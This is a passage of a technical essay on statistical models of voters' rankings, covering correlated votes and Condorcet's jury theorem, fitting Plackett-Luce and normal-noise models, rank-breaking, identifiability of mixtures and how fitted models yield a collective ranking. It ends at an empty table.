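If people voted by tossing fair coins, the typical margin in an electorate of n voters, as a share of the vote, would be proportional to n^(−0.5), so a state with 100 times as many voters would have margins a tenth as large. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this on state results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. The best-fitting exponent was −0.16, so having 100 times as many voters only roughly halves the margin. They found similarly weak effects of electorate size in elections to the US Congress and state legislatures, and in European national elections.

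They then removed the national swing from each year's results and shuffled congressional districts at random between states. The exponent for these artificial states was −0.494, almost exactly what independence predicts. The real margins are therefore due to something that a state's districts have in common or that affects the whole country.

This rejects the coin-tossing model, but not conditional independence given attributes. If Utah's voters are independent and each has a 70 percent chance of voting Republican, Utah's margins will be large no matter how many voters it has. Shuffling the districts removes both lasting differences between states and any regional swings, so we cannot use it to determine which matters more.

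Forecasts are a better test because they already allow for much of what is known about each state. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi cite a forecasting model for presidential elections with errors of about 3.5 percentage points per state, and report that uncertainty about the result is not much smaller in large states. If a million voters were independent and the forecast had their average probability right, the error would be about 0.05 points. An error of 3.5 points corresponds to an effective sample size of about 200, and a correlation of only 0.005 between voters is enough to make a million voters this unpredictable. Some of the error must come from defects in the forecasting model, so 0.005 is an upper estimate of the correlation from shared shocks.

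In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (2001), Mulligan and Hunter found that very close elections were rarer than a model with independent votes predicts. About one in 100,000 votes in elections to Congress, and about one in 15,000 in elections to state legislatures, were cast for a candidate who officially tied or won by a single vote.

Whether voters' rankings are independent affects how votes should be weighted between regions. Under the coin-tossing model, a voter's chance of deciding her region's result is inversely proportional to the square root of the region's population, so weighting regions in proportion to population would favour voters in large regions. Some researchers therefore recommended weights proportional to the square root of population for the European Union's Council of Ministers. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi found that the chance is almost inversely proportional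 to population itself, which makes proportional weights roughly fair.

A single correlation for all pairs of voters is also too simple. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The mathematics and statistics of voting power*, considered models in which voters are the leaves of a tree whose branches might be regions, states and towns. The correlation between two voters falls as the distance between them grows. In such models, the spread of the vote share can keep shrinking as the electorate grows, but more slowly than under independence.

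All of this evidence concerns votes for parties. I expect rankings to be affected in the same way, since a candidate who loses first places because of a scandal should lose second places too. But we can't use ranking data from one survey, such as the sushi data, to test for a shock that all respondents share.

### Condorcet's theorem with correlated jurors

Condorcet's jury theorem relies heavily on independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that if 100,000 independent voters are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.99999999987. They regard this near-infallibility as a reason to reject the theorem's premises.

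Voters can be causally independent, in that no vote influences another, and still be correlated. For example, suppose a government asks its economic advisers at the end of 2007 whether a recession is coming. The advisers never talk to one another, but they have all read the same reports on the banks' balance sheets. If the reports are misleading, most of the advisers will be wrong together.

To restore independence, Dietrich and Spiekermann condition on everything that influences more than one voter. Each voter's probability of being right, α, then depends on how misleading the shared evidence is. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches

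P(α > 1/2) + ½ P(α = 1/2).

A large group is right whenever the evidence leads most people to the right answer. Suppose α is 0.7 on 80 percent of questions and 0.3 on the rest. One voter is right 62 percent of the time, a majority of three 67 percent, and a majority of 101 about 80 percent, which is the limit as the group grows. If the voters were independent and each right 62 percent of the time, a majority of 101 would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

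The correlation between votes here is 0.11, but this does not determine the limit of the majority's accuracy as the number of voters grows. Suppose α is instead 0.51 on 68 percent of questions and 0.85 on the others. One voter is still right about 62 percent of the time and the correlation is still 0.11, but the majority's chance of being right now approaches 1, because α is above one half on every question.

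The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why two assumptions that might save Condorcet's conclusion are rarely plausible together: that voters are independent given the common causes, and that they are more often right than wrong in every case. Conditioning on all the shared evidence makes independence reasonable, but some of that evidence will be misleading, and voters will usually be wrong when it is. Conditioning on less evidence makes it more plausible that voters are more often right than wrong, but leaves their votes correlated.

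#### Opinion leaders

An older model, from Boland, Proschan and Tong in 1989, has an opinion leader. Each voter adopts the leader's opinion with probability π and otherwise uses her own judgement. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, showed that if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between two votes is π². Two votes are linked only if both voters follow the leader, which happens with probability π², and then the votes are identical.

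Suppose the leader and the voters are each right 60 percent of the time. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right with probability 0.6(1 − π), which exceeds one half only if π is below 1/6. Below that threshold, the majority in a large electorate is almost always right, even when the leader is wrong. Above it, the majority is right only when the leader is, so even millions of voters do no better than a single voter. At the threshold, the correlation between two voters is 1/36, or about 0.028.

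Effective sample size is a poor guide to a majority's reliability. At ρ = 0.05, a very large electorate has an effective sample size of 20, and a majority of about 20 independent voters would be right roughly 83 percent of the time. But if the correlation comes from an opinion leader, the electorate's majority is right only 60 percent of the time.

Karge also translates a guarantee for approval voting with any number of alternatives. Suppose 100 voters choose between five alternatives, and voters' own judgements favour the correct one over each rival by 30 percentage points on average. Without a leader, the correct alternative wins with probability at least 0.96. If voters follow a leader 10 percent of the time, and the leader is right half the time, the guaranteed probability drops to 0.48. Both figures are lower bounds, so the actual probabilities may be much higher.

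#### Shared noise and negative correlation

We can also put the shared error directly into a random utility model. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes a simulation in which each adviser's score is normal noise, partly common to the panel and partly specific to that adviser. An adviser is right if its score falls below a cutoff, which happens 70 percent of the time. Fourteen independent advisers would all be wrong about once in 20 million questions. If their scores have a correlation of 0.2, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5 about once in 70. Unanimity is therefore much weaker evidence when advisers share errors than when they are independent. Under Dietrich and Spiekermann's formula, the majority of a very large panel in this model would be right 88 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.2 and 77 percent at 0.5.

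When votes are correlated, a majority can be right less often than its individual members. Suppose that all three voters are right with probability 0.4, and otherwise exactly one of them, chosen at random, is right. Each voter is right 60 percent of the time, but the majority is right only 40 percent of the time, even though the correlation between any two votes is only 0.17. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that negative correlation can help. If exactly one of three voters, chosen at random, is wrong each time, each voter is right two thirds of the time and the majority is always right.

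#### Large electorates and rankings

*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) probably has the most general positive result for large electorates. Pivato assumes that each voter's expected vote points to the correct outcome and that the average covariance between voters' errors approaches zero as the electorate grows. The probability that the voting rule returns the correct outcome then approaches one. In 1992, Krishna Ladha had proved much the same result for majority votes between two alternatives. Pivato's theorem also covers plurality, Borda, Kemeny and rules that always select a Condorcet winner, so it applies to rankings.

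The theorem allows strong correlation between friends, as long as most pairs of voters are nearly uncorrelated. It does not cover a national shock that affects everyone, because the average covariance then stays above zero. Papers such as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) derive the correlations from communication between voters, which a later section discusses.

### Impartial culture and semi-random voters

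Social choice theorists often need to know how common an event such as a majority cycle is without data on any particular electorate. They traditionally assume *impartial culture*, under which each voter independently draws one of the m! rankings with equal probability. Any random utility model with equal means and independent, identically distributed noise produces impartial culture.

Under impartial culture, every pair of alternatives is tied on average, so chance decides each majority no matter how many people vote. With three alternatives, about 8.8 percent of large electorates have no Condorcet winner. Ilia Tsetlin, Michel Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman showed in 2003 that any departure from impartial culture makes cycles rarer in very large electorates, unless the underlying preferences are cyclic. So the assumption is useful as a pessimistic benchmark, but not as a description of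 real voters.

A common variant, *impartial anonymous culture*, makes every possible set of ranking counts equally likely, so voters' rankings are no longer independent. By de Finetti's theorem, it amounts to drawing the probabilities of the rankings uniformly at random and then drawing each voter's ranking independently from those probabilities. With three alternatives, two voters submit the same ranking with probability 2/7, compared with 1/6 under impartial culture. Cycles are rarer, occurring in 6.25 percent of large electorates, because the randomly drawn probabilities usually give each pair a clear majority.

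In *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, Xia (2020) allows voters to have different distributions over rankings. An imagined adversary chooses each voter's distribution from a permitted set to make some bad event as likely as possible. The voters then draw their rankings independently. This *semi-random* model adapts smoothed analysis, which computer scientists use to study how algorithms perform on difficult inputs with a little noise added.

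Xia proved that the probability of a majority cycle that the adversary can achieve either falls exponentially with the number of voters or does not approach zero. It falls exponentially if no mixture of the permitted distributions has a majority cycle, counting ties as possible links in a cycle. Suppose each voter follows a Mallows model with central ranking abc, and the adversary can choose only each voter's φ, between 0.1 and 0.9. Every voter is more likely than not to place a above b, b above c and a above c, so a large electorate will almost never have a cycle.

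If the adversary can also choose the central rankings, he can assign abc, bca and cab to a third of the voters each. With φ = 1/2, a voter places a above b with probability 2/3 if her central ranking is abc or cab, and 5/21 if it is bca. The average across voters is 52.4 percent, and by symmetry b beats c and c beats a by the same margin. A large electorate will then almost certainly have a majority cycle.

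Votes are independent in Xia's model, even though Xia describes the voters' underlying preferences as arbitrarily correlated. The adversary fixes each voter's distribution before any votes are drawn, and the noise is independent, so this is the case of independent voters with different attributes. Xia defends the independence assumption as standard in random utility models and regression. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) uses a slightly more restrictive model and identifies independent noise across rankings as the critical assumption in both models.

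A shared shock would change the results. Suppose the voters' distributions normally rule out cycles in large electorates, but in one election out of 100 some event divides the voters into the three cyclic groups above. As the electorate grows, the probability of a cycle would then approach 1 percent instead of zero.

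## Estimating the model from observed rankings

Analysts usually fit a random utility model by maximum likelihood. If voters are independent, the log-likelihood is a sum with one term per voter. Each term has a simple formula in Plackett-Luce, but in most other models it is the logarithm of an integral with one dimension per alternative. Analysts must then recompute these integrals at every step of the search for the best parameters.

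### Fitting Plackett-Luce

In the race between alternatives, each alternative's weight is its arrival rate. If we could see the arrival times, we would estimate this rate as the alternative's number of arrivals divided by the total time spent waiting for it. Rankings do not contain the times, but the expected wait for the next arrival is 1/W, where W is the total weight of the remaining alternatives. So we can start with any weights, use them to calculate the expected waits, re-estimate the weights from those waits, and repeat. We leave out the last arrival in each ranking and the wait for it, since last place involves no choice.

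For the 21 voters from the first section, the calculation starts with a weight of 1 for each alternative. The expected wait is then 1/3 for first place and 1/2 for second. Alternative a comes first or second on 10 ballots. It is available for first place on all 21 ballots and for second place on the 13 where another alternative came first, so its total wait is 21/3 + 13/2 = 13.5, and its new weight is 10/13.5 = 0.74. The same calculation gives 1.17 for b and 1.07 for c. After a few more rounds, the weights settle in the proportions 0.24, 0.40 and 0.36. The model therefore predicts that a gets 24 percent of first places, but a actually got 38 percent. Many voters rank a either first or last, and a single weight cannot represent that.

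Ernst Zermelo published this method for pairs in 1929. The method can be slow, and *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (Yeung, Kaiser and Radicchi, 2025) extended Mark Newman's faster version from pairs to whole rankings. The new formula counts each win in proportion to the weight of the alternatives beaten, and divides by the expected waits in only the contests that the alternative lost. The number of iterations fell from 14 to about 8 for 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and from 534 to about 8 for 153 students' rankings of seven courses.

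The unobserved times also help with Bayesian estimation, which produces a distribution over the weights instead of a single estimate. Given the times, a gamma prior for a weight leads to a gamma posterior, so a program can alternate between drawing times and drawing weights. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls this form of the model particularly convenient for Bayesian inference. *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data* uses this form to average over the weights exactly while sorting voters and alternatives into groups.

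### Concavity and finite estimates

If the log-likelihood is concave, every local maximum is also a global one, so a search that always moves uphill cannot get stuck on a lower peak. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved in 2012 that the log-likelihood of a location family is concave in the means if the noise density of every alternative is *log-concave*, meaning that its logarithm is concave. Normal noise qualifies because the logarithm of its density is a downward parabola. Gumbel and Laplace noise also qualify. The paper also lists Cauchy noise, but this is a mistake because the logarithm of the Cauchy density curves upwards in the tails.

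The ranking abc illustrates why the theorem holds. It occurs when θ(a) + ζ(a) > θ(b) + ζ(b) > θ(c) + ζ(c). These inequalities are linear, so if two combinations of means and noise satisfy them, any weighted average of the two does as well. The combinations that produce abc therefore form a convex set. András Prékopa proved that integrating a log-concave density over the noise values in such a set gives a log-concave function of the means. The log-probability of each ranking is therefore concave, and so is the sum of these log-probabilities.

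A concave function may have no maximum. If every voter ranks c last, lowering c's mean always makes the profile more probable, so there is no finite estimate. The same happens if every voter ranks all members of some group above all other alternatives. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that, with one mean fixed at zero, the set of maximizers is bounded exactly when no group of alternatives is unanimously ranked above the rest. L. R. Ford had proved this for the Plackett-Luce model in 1957.

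In the proof, an arrow runs from x to y whenever at least one voter ranks x above y. If no group is unanimously above the rest, we can follow arrows from any alternative to any other. Some voter must rank the starting alternative, a, above another, so we can reach that one. Some voter must then rank one of these two above a third, and so on until we have reached them all. Each arrow from x to y limits how far y's mean can exceed x's. If the gap were too large, that voter's ranking would be so improbable that equal means would fit the whole profile better. Adding up the limits along a route from a to b, and along another from b to a, bounds the difference between their means in both directions.

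In small samples, unanimity is common and the estimates are often infinite. Yeung and colleagues avoid this with a prior that has the same effect as giving each alternative one extra win and one extra loss against an average competitor. The drawback is that the prior pulls the weights closer together, which matters most when there are few rankings.

When the model includes attributes, the means are linear functions of the intrinsic utilities δ and the matrix B, so the log-likelihood is also concave in δ and B. But if two different choices of δ and B give every voter the same means, as with the two cars in the earlier example, the likelihood is constant along the line between them. This is why Azari Soufiani and colleagues added the identifiability condition in their 2013 paper, although it does not guarantee finite estimates.

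### Monte Carlo expectation-maximization

If we knew every voter's utilities, the best estimate of an alternative's mean under normal noise would be its average utility across voters. *Expectation-maximization* (EM) fills in missing data with expected values under the current parameters, re-estimates the parameters, and repeats. The method for Plackett-Luce above is an example, with arrival times as the missing data. With normal noise, the missing data are the utilities. Their expected values given a ranking generally have no formula, so Azari Soufiani and colleagues estimate them by simulation. For noise with a variance of 1, the steps are as follows.

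1. Choose starting means, such as zero for every alternative, and give each voter utilities that match her ranking. A voter who submitted abc might start with 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5.
2. Pick one of her alternatives at random and redraw its utility from its normal distribution, truncated so that the ranking stays the same. The new value for b must lie between −0.5 and 1.2, while a needs only to stay above b. Repeating this many times is called *Gibbs sampling*, and it produces draws from the distribution of her utilities given her ranking.
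3. Average the draws to estimate her expected utility for each alternative.
4. Average these expected utilities across voters to get the new means, and return to step 2.

If all the means are zero, a voter's expected utilities for the alternatives she ranks first, second and third are 0.85, 0 and −0.85. Averaging these over the 21 voters gives first-round means of −0.12 for a, 0.08 for b and 0.04 for c. In later rounds, the expected utilities depend on both the place and the alternative that holds it. The means converge, with b about 0.05 above c and 0.29 above a.

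Successive draws resemble one another, so the program keeps only some of them. It also reduces the simulation error by replacing single draws with averages of several draws between the same two neighbours. In tests on simulated rankings of five and ten alternatives, 4,000 draws and at most three rounds were usually enough to recover the order of the means. Azari Soufiani and colleagues suggest stopping once the simulation error is much smaller than the gaps between means. This is reasonable if only the order matters, but it may take far more draws to order two nearly tied alternatives.

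In 2012, a hundred rounds of the method took 13.3 seconds per voter on a desktop computer, so 5,000 voters would have taken more than 18 hours. However, the work for different voters can run in parallel.

Adding attributes changes only the last step. If the noise is normal, this step becomes a least-squares regression of the expected utilities on the attributes. For other noise distributions, Azari Soufiani and colleagues take one or more steps of Newton's method, which is enough as long as each round improves the fit.

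### Does normal noise fit better?

Azari Soufiani and colleagues compared normal noise with Plackett-Luce on the sushi survey and on 280 votes on 15 candidates in an election. They let the variance of the normal noise differ between alternatives and estimated the variances along with the means. The table shows the differences between the two models when fitted to 50 randomly chosen rankings, with standard deviations in brackets. Positive differences in log-likelihood favour the normal model, as do negative differences in BIC and in the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes extra parameters less heavily than BIC does.

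| Normal model minus Plackett-Luce | Sushi | Election |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, fitted rankings | 22.6 (6.3) | 44.8 (15.8) |
| Log-likelihood, 100 other rankings | 40.1 (5.1) | 87.4 (30.5) |
| AIC | −35.2 (12.6) | −79.6 (31.6) |
| BIC | −6.1 (12.6) | −50.5 (31.6) |

The second row is the most convincing evidence because extra parameters do not automatically improve predictions of new rankings. The normal model gave a typical new sushi ranking about 1.5 times the probability that Plackett-Luce did, and a typical new ballot about 2.4 times. With only 10 rankings, none of the differences was significant.

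The two information criteria are weaker evidence. On the sushi data, the BIC advantage was only half its standard deviation. The published AIC values also seem to include only half the usual penalty, and the full penalty would reduce the AIC advantage on sushi from 35 to 25. The BIC values imply ten extra parameters in both data sets, which is correct for the ten kinds of sushi. But if the election test used all 15 candidates, it should have 15 extra parameters, and the BIC advantage would shrink from 50.5 to about 31, roughly one standard deviation.

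The experiment also changed both the shape of the noise and whether each alternative could have its own variance, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from each change. Separate variances may account for much of it, because they let the model represent alternatives that voters either love or hate, which Plackett-Luce cannot do. They also remove the guarantee of concavity, since the theorem covers only noise of a fixed shape. The EM method still runs, but it may stop at a local maximum.

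Azari Soufiani and colleagues also checked how stable the election results were, this time with all variances fixed at 1. They treated the order estimated from all 280 votes as the truth and tried to recover it from random subsets. With half the votes, the average Kendall correlation was a little above 0.4, which they call a fair estimate. I would call this result fairly unstable, because a correlation of 0.4 means that the two orders rank about 30 percent of pairs differently.

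### Breaking rankings into pairs

A faster approach, *rank-breaking*, turns each ranking into pairwise comparisons and fits the model to those. Under normal noise, the probability that a beats b is a single value of Φ, however many alternatives there are. The analyst can use every pair in a ranking or only some of them, but the wrong selection produces errors that do not disappear with more data.

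In a Plackett-Luce model with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for a, b and c, a beats b with probability 3/5. If we compare only each voter's first and last places, only the rankings acb and bca count for a and b. They have probabilities 1/6 and 1/12, so a appears to win two thirds of the time. If we instead compare first place with all lower places, a beats b whenever a is first and loses whenever b is first. These events have probabilities 1/2 and 1/3, which gives the correct value of 3/5.

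IIA makes it valid to compare the item in each place with every item below it. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, proved that a breaking is consistent for Plackett-Luce if and only if, for each place, it gives equal weight to every comparison with a lower place. For normal noise with equal variances, only the breaking that weights all pairs equally is consistent. In the earlier Thurstone example, a beats b with probability 0.60, but comparing only first places with lower places would give 0.606.

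Zhao and Xia then maximize a *composite likelihood*. For each ordered pair of alternatives (a, b), they multiply the share of comparisons that a won against b by the logarithm of the model's probability that a beats b, and add up the results. They can give some pairs more weight than others, as long as the weights are symmetric and connect all the alternatives. If the noise is normal or Gumbel and the comparisons connect all the alternatives, the composite log-likelihood is strictly concave, so it has at most one maximum.

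However, the comparisons from one ranking are not independent. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives an example with three equally weighted answers to a question, only one of which is correct. The correct answer beats each of the others with probability 1/2, but it beats both with probability 1/3, rather than the 1/4 that independence would imply. The estimates still converge to the truth, but the dependence affects their standard errors. An analyst who treated a ranking of ten alternatives as 45 independent comparisons would be far too confident. Zhao and Xia derive a large-sample formula that accounts for the dependence.

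The *generalized method of moments*, an alternative to likelihood, chooses the parameters whose predicted frequencies, such as how often a beats b, come closest to the observed ones. Azari Soufiani and coauthors applied it to broken rankings in 2013 and 2014. In Zhao and Xia's simulations with ten alternatives and normal noise, composite likelihood was faster and more accurate than the method of moments. *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) gives large-sample theory for moment estimates of Thurstone's model when the number of alternatives grows with the data.

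For Plackett-Luce, the main competitor is a spectral method by Lucas Maystre and Matthias Grossglauser, which *Spectral Survival Analysis* (2025) explains. The weights that maximize the likelihood satisfy the same equations as the long-run shares of time a random walk spends at each alternative, if the walk moves from losing alternatives to those that beat them. The method computes these shares, uses them to update the walk's transition rates, and repeats. In Zhao and Xia's simulations, two rounds of the method were more accurate than composite likelihood but slower. An earlier rank-breaking method by Ashish Khetan and Sewoong Oh was the fastest and least accurate of the three.

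Yeung and colleagues tested how much information is lost by breaking rankings into pairs. They repeatedly fitted Plackett-Luce to 80 percent of a data set, either directly or using all the pairs, and predicted the other 20 percent. The direct fit predicted better for football tournaments, lists of authors, and surveys about sushi and courses. For a 2009 election at the American Psychological Association, the two methods did about equally well. Since the direct fit now takes only a few iterations, there is little reason to break complete rankings into pairs when fitting Plackett-Luce, though the case for pairs is much stronger with normal noise.

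*Generalized Engression Models* fits the model by simulating whole rankings, without using likelihoods or pairwise comparisons. A neural network turns a voter's attributes and random noise into scores, and sorting the scores gives a simulated ranking. Training minimizes the average distance between simulated and observed rankings, minus half the average distance between two simulated rankings. Without the second term, the network would minimize the loss by giving similar voters the same central ranking every time. In one three-alternative simulation that violated IIA, the method reproduced the probabilities of all six rankings almost exactly, while Plackett-Luce could not, even with flexible attribute effects.

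### Partial rankings

Voters often rank only some of the alternatives, and the analyst has to decide how to interpret the omissions. Suppose a ballot lists b and then c but not a, and the weights are again 3, 2 and 1. If the voter never considered a, we can ignore it, and the ballot has probability 2/3. If she left a out because she likes it least, her ranking is bca, which has probability 1/12.

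Both cases are easy to handle in Plackett-Luce. If a voter ranks only her top few alternatives, we multiply the probabilities of only those choices. If she ranks a subset, we apply the usual formula to that subset. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* points out that the probability is the same whether she considered only the subset or ranked everything and then deleted the rest.

In their election data, Azari Soufiani and colleagues placed unlisted candidates below all the listed ones, in no particular order. This changes only which linear inequalities the utilities must satisfy, so the log-likelihood remains concave.

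Other kinds of partial ranking are harder. In *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), Khetan and Oh give the example of a person who names her favourite item, her next three in no order, her fifth and her least favourite. The direct formula adds up the probabilities of all six orders of the unordered three. For an unordered group of ten, it would have 3.6 million terms. Their *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) describes pairwise rank-breaking as the common remedy.

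### When can we recover voter types?

EM can also fit a mixture of several Plackett-Luce models, one for each type of voter. Given the current weights, we calculate the probability that each voter belongs to each type, then refit each type's model with the voters weighted by these probabilities. But two different mixtures can imply the same distribution over rankings, in which case no amount of data can distinguish them.

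Here is an example with three alternatives and two types.

| | Share of voters | Weights for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 20% | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
| | 80% | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Population 2 | 70% | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| | 30% | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |

In both populations, alternative a comes first on 52 percent of ballots, second on 29.3 percent and last on 18.7 percent, and b and c are interchangeable. Each of the six rankings therefore has the same probability in one population as in the other. But a fifth of the first population likes a least, while both types in the second like a best.

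The example follows a construction in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016), which proves that a mixture of k types is not identifiable with 2k − 1 or fewer alternatives. Two types are always identifiable with four or more alternatives. For larger numbers of types, the paper proves a weaker result for complete rankings. With m ≥ 6 alternatives, almost all parameter values are identifiable if the number of types is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, which allows 2 types with six alternatives, 6 with eight and 24 with ten.

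They warn that this affects the voting blocs that Gormley and Murphy found in Ireland. Four blocs would need at least eight candidates to escape the negative result, but the 1997 election had five. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the poll equally well. However, the theorem proves only that some parameter values have an equally good alternative, so the published blocs could still be unique. An analyst in this position should at least run the fit from many starting points and check whether equally good solutions lead to the same conclusions.

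For two types and four alternatives, Zhao and colleagues also fitted the mixture by the method of moments, using the frequencies of 20 events. These were the four possible first choices, the 12 possible ordered top-two pairs and four complete rankings. In simulations, this method was much faster than Gormley and Murphy's version of EM and about as accurate.

Partial rankings can be enough to identify a mixture of two types. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves this for rankings of the top three, for rankings of the top two combined with pairwise comparisons, for choices from sets of two, three and four, and for rankings of four alternatives at a time.

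Pairwise comparisons alone are much less informative than longer rankings. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies people who rank a language model's answers by different standards. In a simulation with three or four types, a mixture fitted to pairs sorted the rankings into types no better than random guessing, while one fitted to longer rankings recovered them.

Since people rarely rank many answers, Li and colleagues generate extra answers with a language model and place them below all the ranked ones. They prove that this makes the mixture identifiable if there are at least as many extra answers as types and the extra answers have distinct scores within each type. But nobody has ranked the extra answers, so the added information comes from assuming that people would like them less than the ranked ones. This assumption matched a scoring model's output in about 81 percent of cases.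 On real data, Li and colleagues' method improved the accuracy of sorting rankings into types by an average of 43.7 percent over a single Plackett-Luce model or a mixture fitted to pairs. Tripling the length of the rankings with generated answers improved performance by only 4.6 percent over fitting the same mixture to the original rankings, so most of the benefit probably came from using whole rankings and allowing several types.

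## From a fitted model to a collective ranking

A fitted model gives mean utilities and the probability of every ranking, but a group making a decision needs a single ranking or a single winner. In Plackett-Luce, and in Thurstone's model with equal variances, position dominance and pairwise majorities in a large electorate both follow the order of the mean utilities, so the usual voting rules all return that order. Azari Soufiani and colleagues therefore rank the alternatives by their means.

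When voters' attributes matter, sensible methods of getting a ranking from the model can give different rankings. In the earlier example, candidate a favours spending in the cities (z = 1), c favours the countryside (z = −1) and b is neutral (z = 0). Here we set B = 0.5, keep the same δ and Gumbel noise, and assume that 70 percent of voters live in cities (x = 1) and 30 percent live in remote villages that depend heavily on public money (x = −3). The mean utilities for a, b and c are then 0.5, 0.2 and −0.5 among city voters, and −1.5, 0.2 and 1.5 among villagers.

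| Method | Scores of a, b and c | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic utility δ | 0, 0.2, 0 | b, then a and c tied |
| δ after recoding city voters as x = 0 | 0.5, 0.2, −0.5 | a, b, c |
| Average utility over all voters | −0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | b, c, a |
| Borda points per predicted ballot | 0.97, 1.08, 0.94 | b, a, c |
| Share of first places on predicted ballots | 34.3%, 30.8%, 34.9% | c, a, b |

Every candidate wins under at least one method, even though all the methods use the same fitted model. Pairwise majorities give the same ranking as Borda here, since b beats both rivals and a beats c with 52.6 percent.

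### Why δ is not a collective ranking

Azari Soufiani and colleagues use the order of δ as the collective ranking when the model includes attributes. But δ describes only a voter whose attributes are all zero, so it depends on how the attributes are coded. If we measure x from a new origin x₀, we have to replace each δⱼ with δⱼ + x₀Bzⱼ to keep every voter's utilities the same.

Moving the origin to x = 1 adds 0.5 to δ for a and subtracts 0.5 for c, so a ranks first instead of b. Moving it to the villagers, at x = −3, gives δ values of −1.5 for a, 0.2 for b and 1.5 for c, so c ranks first. Candidate b has the highest δ only if the origin is between −0.4 and 0.4. An analyst who enters age in years without centring it would be ranking the alternatives by the preferences of a person aged zero.

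The remedy is to state which population the decision is for and average the utilities over it. If the population's average attributes are x̄, the average utility of alternative j is δⱼ + x̄Bzⱼ. Changing the origin changes δⱼ and x̄Bzⱼ by opposite amounts, so their sum stays the same. In the example, x̄ is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) = −0.2, which gives the third row of the table. If the attributes are centred on the population's averages, δⱼ is itself the average utility.

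The population should be the people the decision concerns, who may not be the people surveyed. If city voters answer more readily and make up 90 percent of the sample, the sample average of x is 0.6. Centring on that average would rank a first at 0.3, followed by b at 0.2 and c at −0.3.

### Comparing utilities between voters

Averaging also assumes that utilities can be compared between voters. Candidate c has a higher average utility than a because each villager prefers c by 3 units, whereas each city voter prefers a by only 1. The villagers therefore contribute 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 in favour of c, which exceeds the city voters' 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 in favour of a.

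However, we cannot tell from rankings alone whether voters have strong preferences or vote carefully. We observe only that 95 percent of villagers place c above a, while 73 percent of city voters place a above c. If villagers merely fill in their ballots more carefully, averaging utilities gives more weight to careful voters.

The result depends on how we compare utilities. If we rescale each voter's mean utilities so that her worst candidate gets 0 and her best gets 1, the averages are 0.70 for a, 0.66 for b and 0.30 for c, which moves a from last place to first.

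In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues also want to maximize the sum of utilities, but acknowledge that this is not appropriate for every decision. One can measure a person's utilities by asking her to choose between gambles, but they note that this provides little basis for comparing her utilities with someone else's. They consider it reasonable to assume that utilities are comparable in applications such as recommending products to a group. I would be more hesitant to assume this in elections, where equal votes are part of what makes the result acceptable.

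### Voting on predicted rankings

An analyst can avoid comparing utilities by predicting each person's ranking and applying a voting rule to the predictions. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, by Kahng, Lee and colleagues, describes such a system for a non-profit that distributes donated food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each answered about 100 questions on which of two organizations should receive a donation. The system learned a separate model for each person, using seven features such as the distance between donor and recipient. For each new donation, it predicts everyone's ranking of hundreds of possible recipients and combines the rankings.

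The predictions were correct for about 90 percent of pairs, so the voting rule should produce results that prediction errors rarely change. Kahng and colleagues assumed that each predicted ranking follows a Mallows model centred on that person's true ranking. They proved that if two alternatives have sufficiently different average Borda scores, the probability that errors reverse their order falls exponentially with the number of voters. Rules that always return the majority ranking when one exists have no such guarantee, even if the true majorities are large.

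Prediction errors can reverse a large majority. Suppose that 60 percent of voters place a directly above b, while the other 40 percent place b at the top of a long list and a at the bottom. If the predictions order neighbours correctly two thirds of the time and never confuse the top with the bottom, then only 0.6 × 2/3 = 40 percent of the predicted rankings place a above b. Adding voters does not correct this. Borda ranks b above a on both the true and the predicted rankings, because it considers how far apart the two are.

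The guarantee for Borda relies on errors being independent between voters, which is unlikely if all the models leave out the same important feature.

### Maximum likelihood as a voting rule

A third approach is to pool everyone's answers and fit a single set of utilities. For kidney exchanges, Freedman and coauthors asked online workers which of two patients should receive a kidney, then fitted the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is Plackett-Luce for pairs. The workers are very unlikely to share one set of utilities, so the usual statistical justification for maximum likelihood is weak. We can instead judge the method as a voting rule, by whether it satisfies *axioms*, which are conditions a reasonable rule should meet.

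Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested four axioms on a class of models that includes Bradley–Terry and Thurstone. Maximum likelihood satisfies two of them:

- *Pareto efficiency*. If a beats b more often than it loses to b, and also has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other alternative, then a's estimated utility is at least as high as b's. Otherwise, exchanging the two estimates would fit the data better.
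- *Monotonicity*. An extra comparison that a wins against b never lowers a relative to any other alternative, and never raises b. This is harder to prove, because one new comparison can change every estimate. It can even reverse the order of two other alternatives.

The axiom of *pairwise majority consistency* requires the fitted order to match the majority ranking whenever one exists. Maximum likelihood fails this axiom, as a small data set shows. The last column gives the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities.

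| Pair | Wins | Observed share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|
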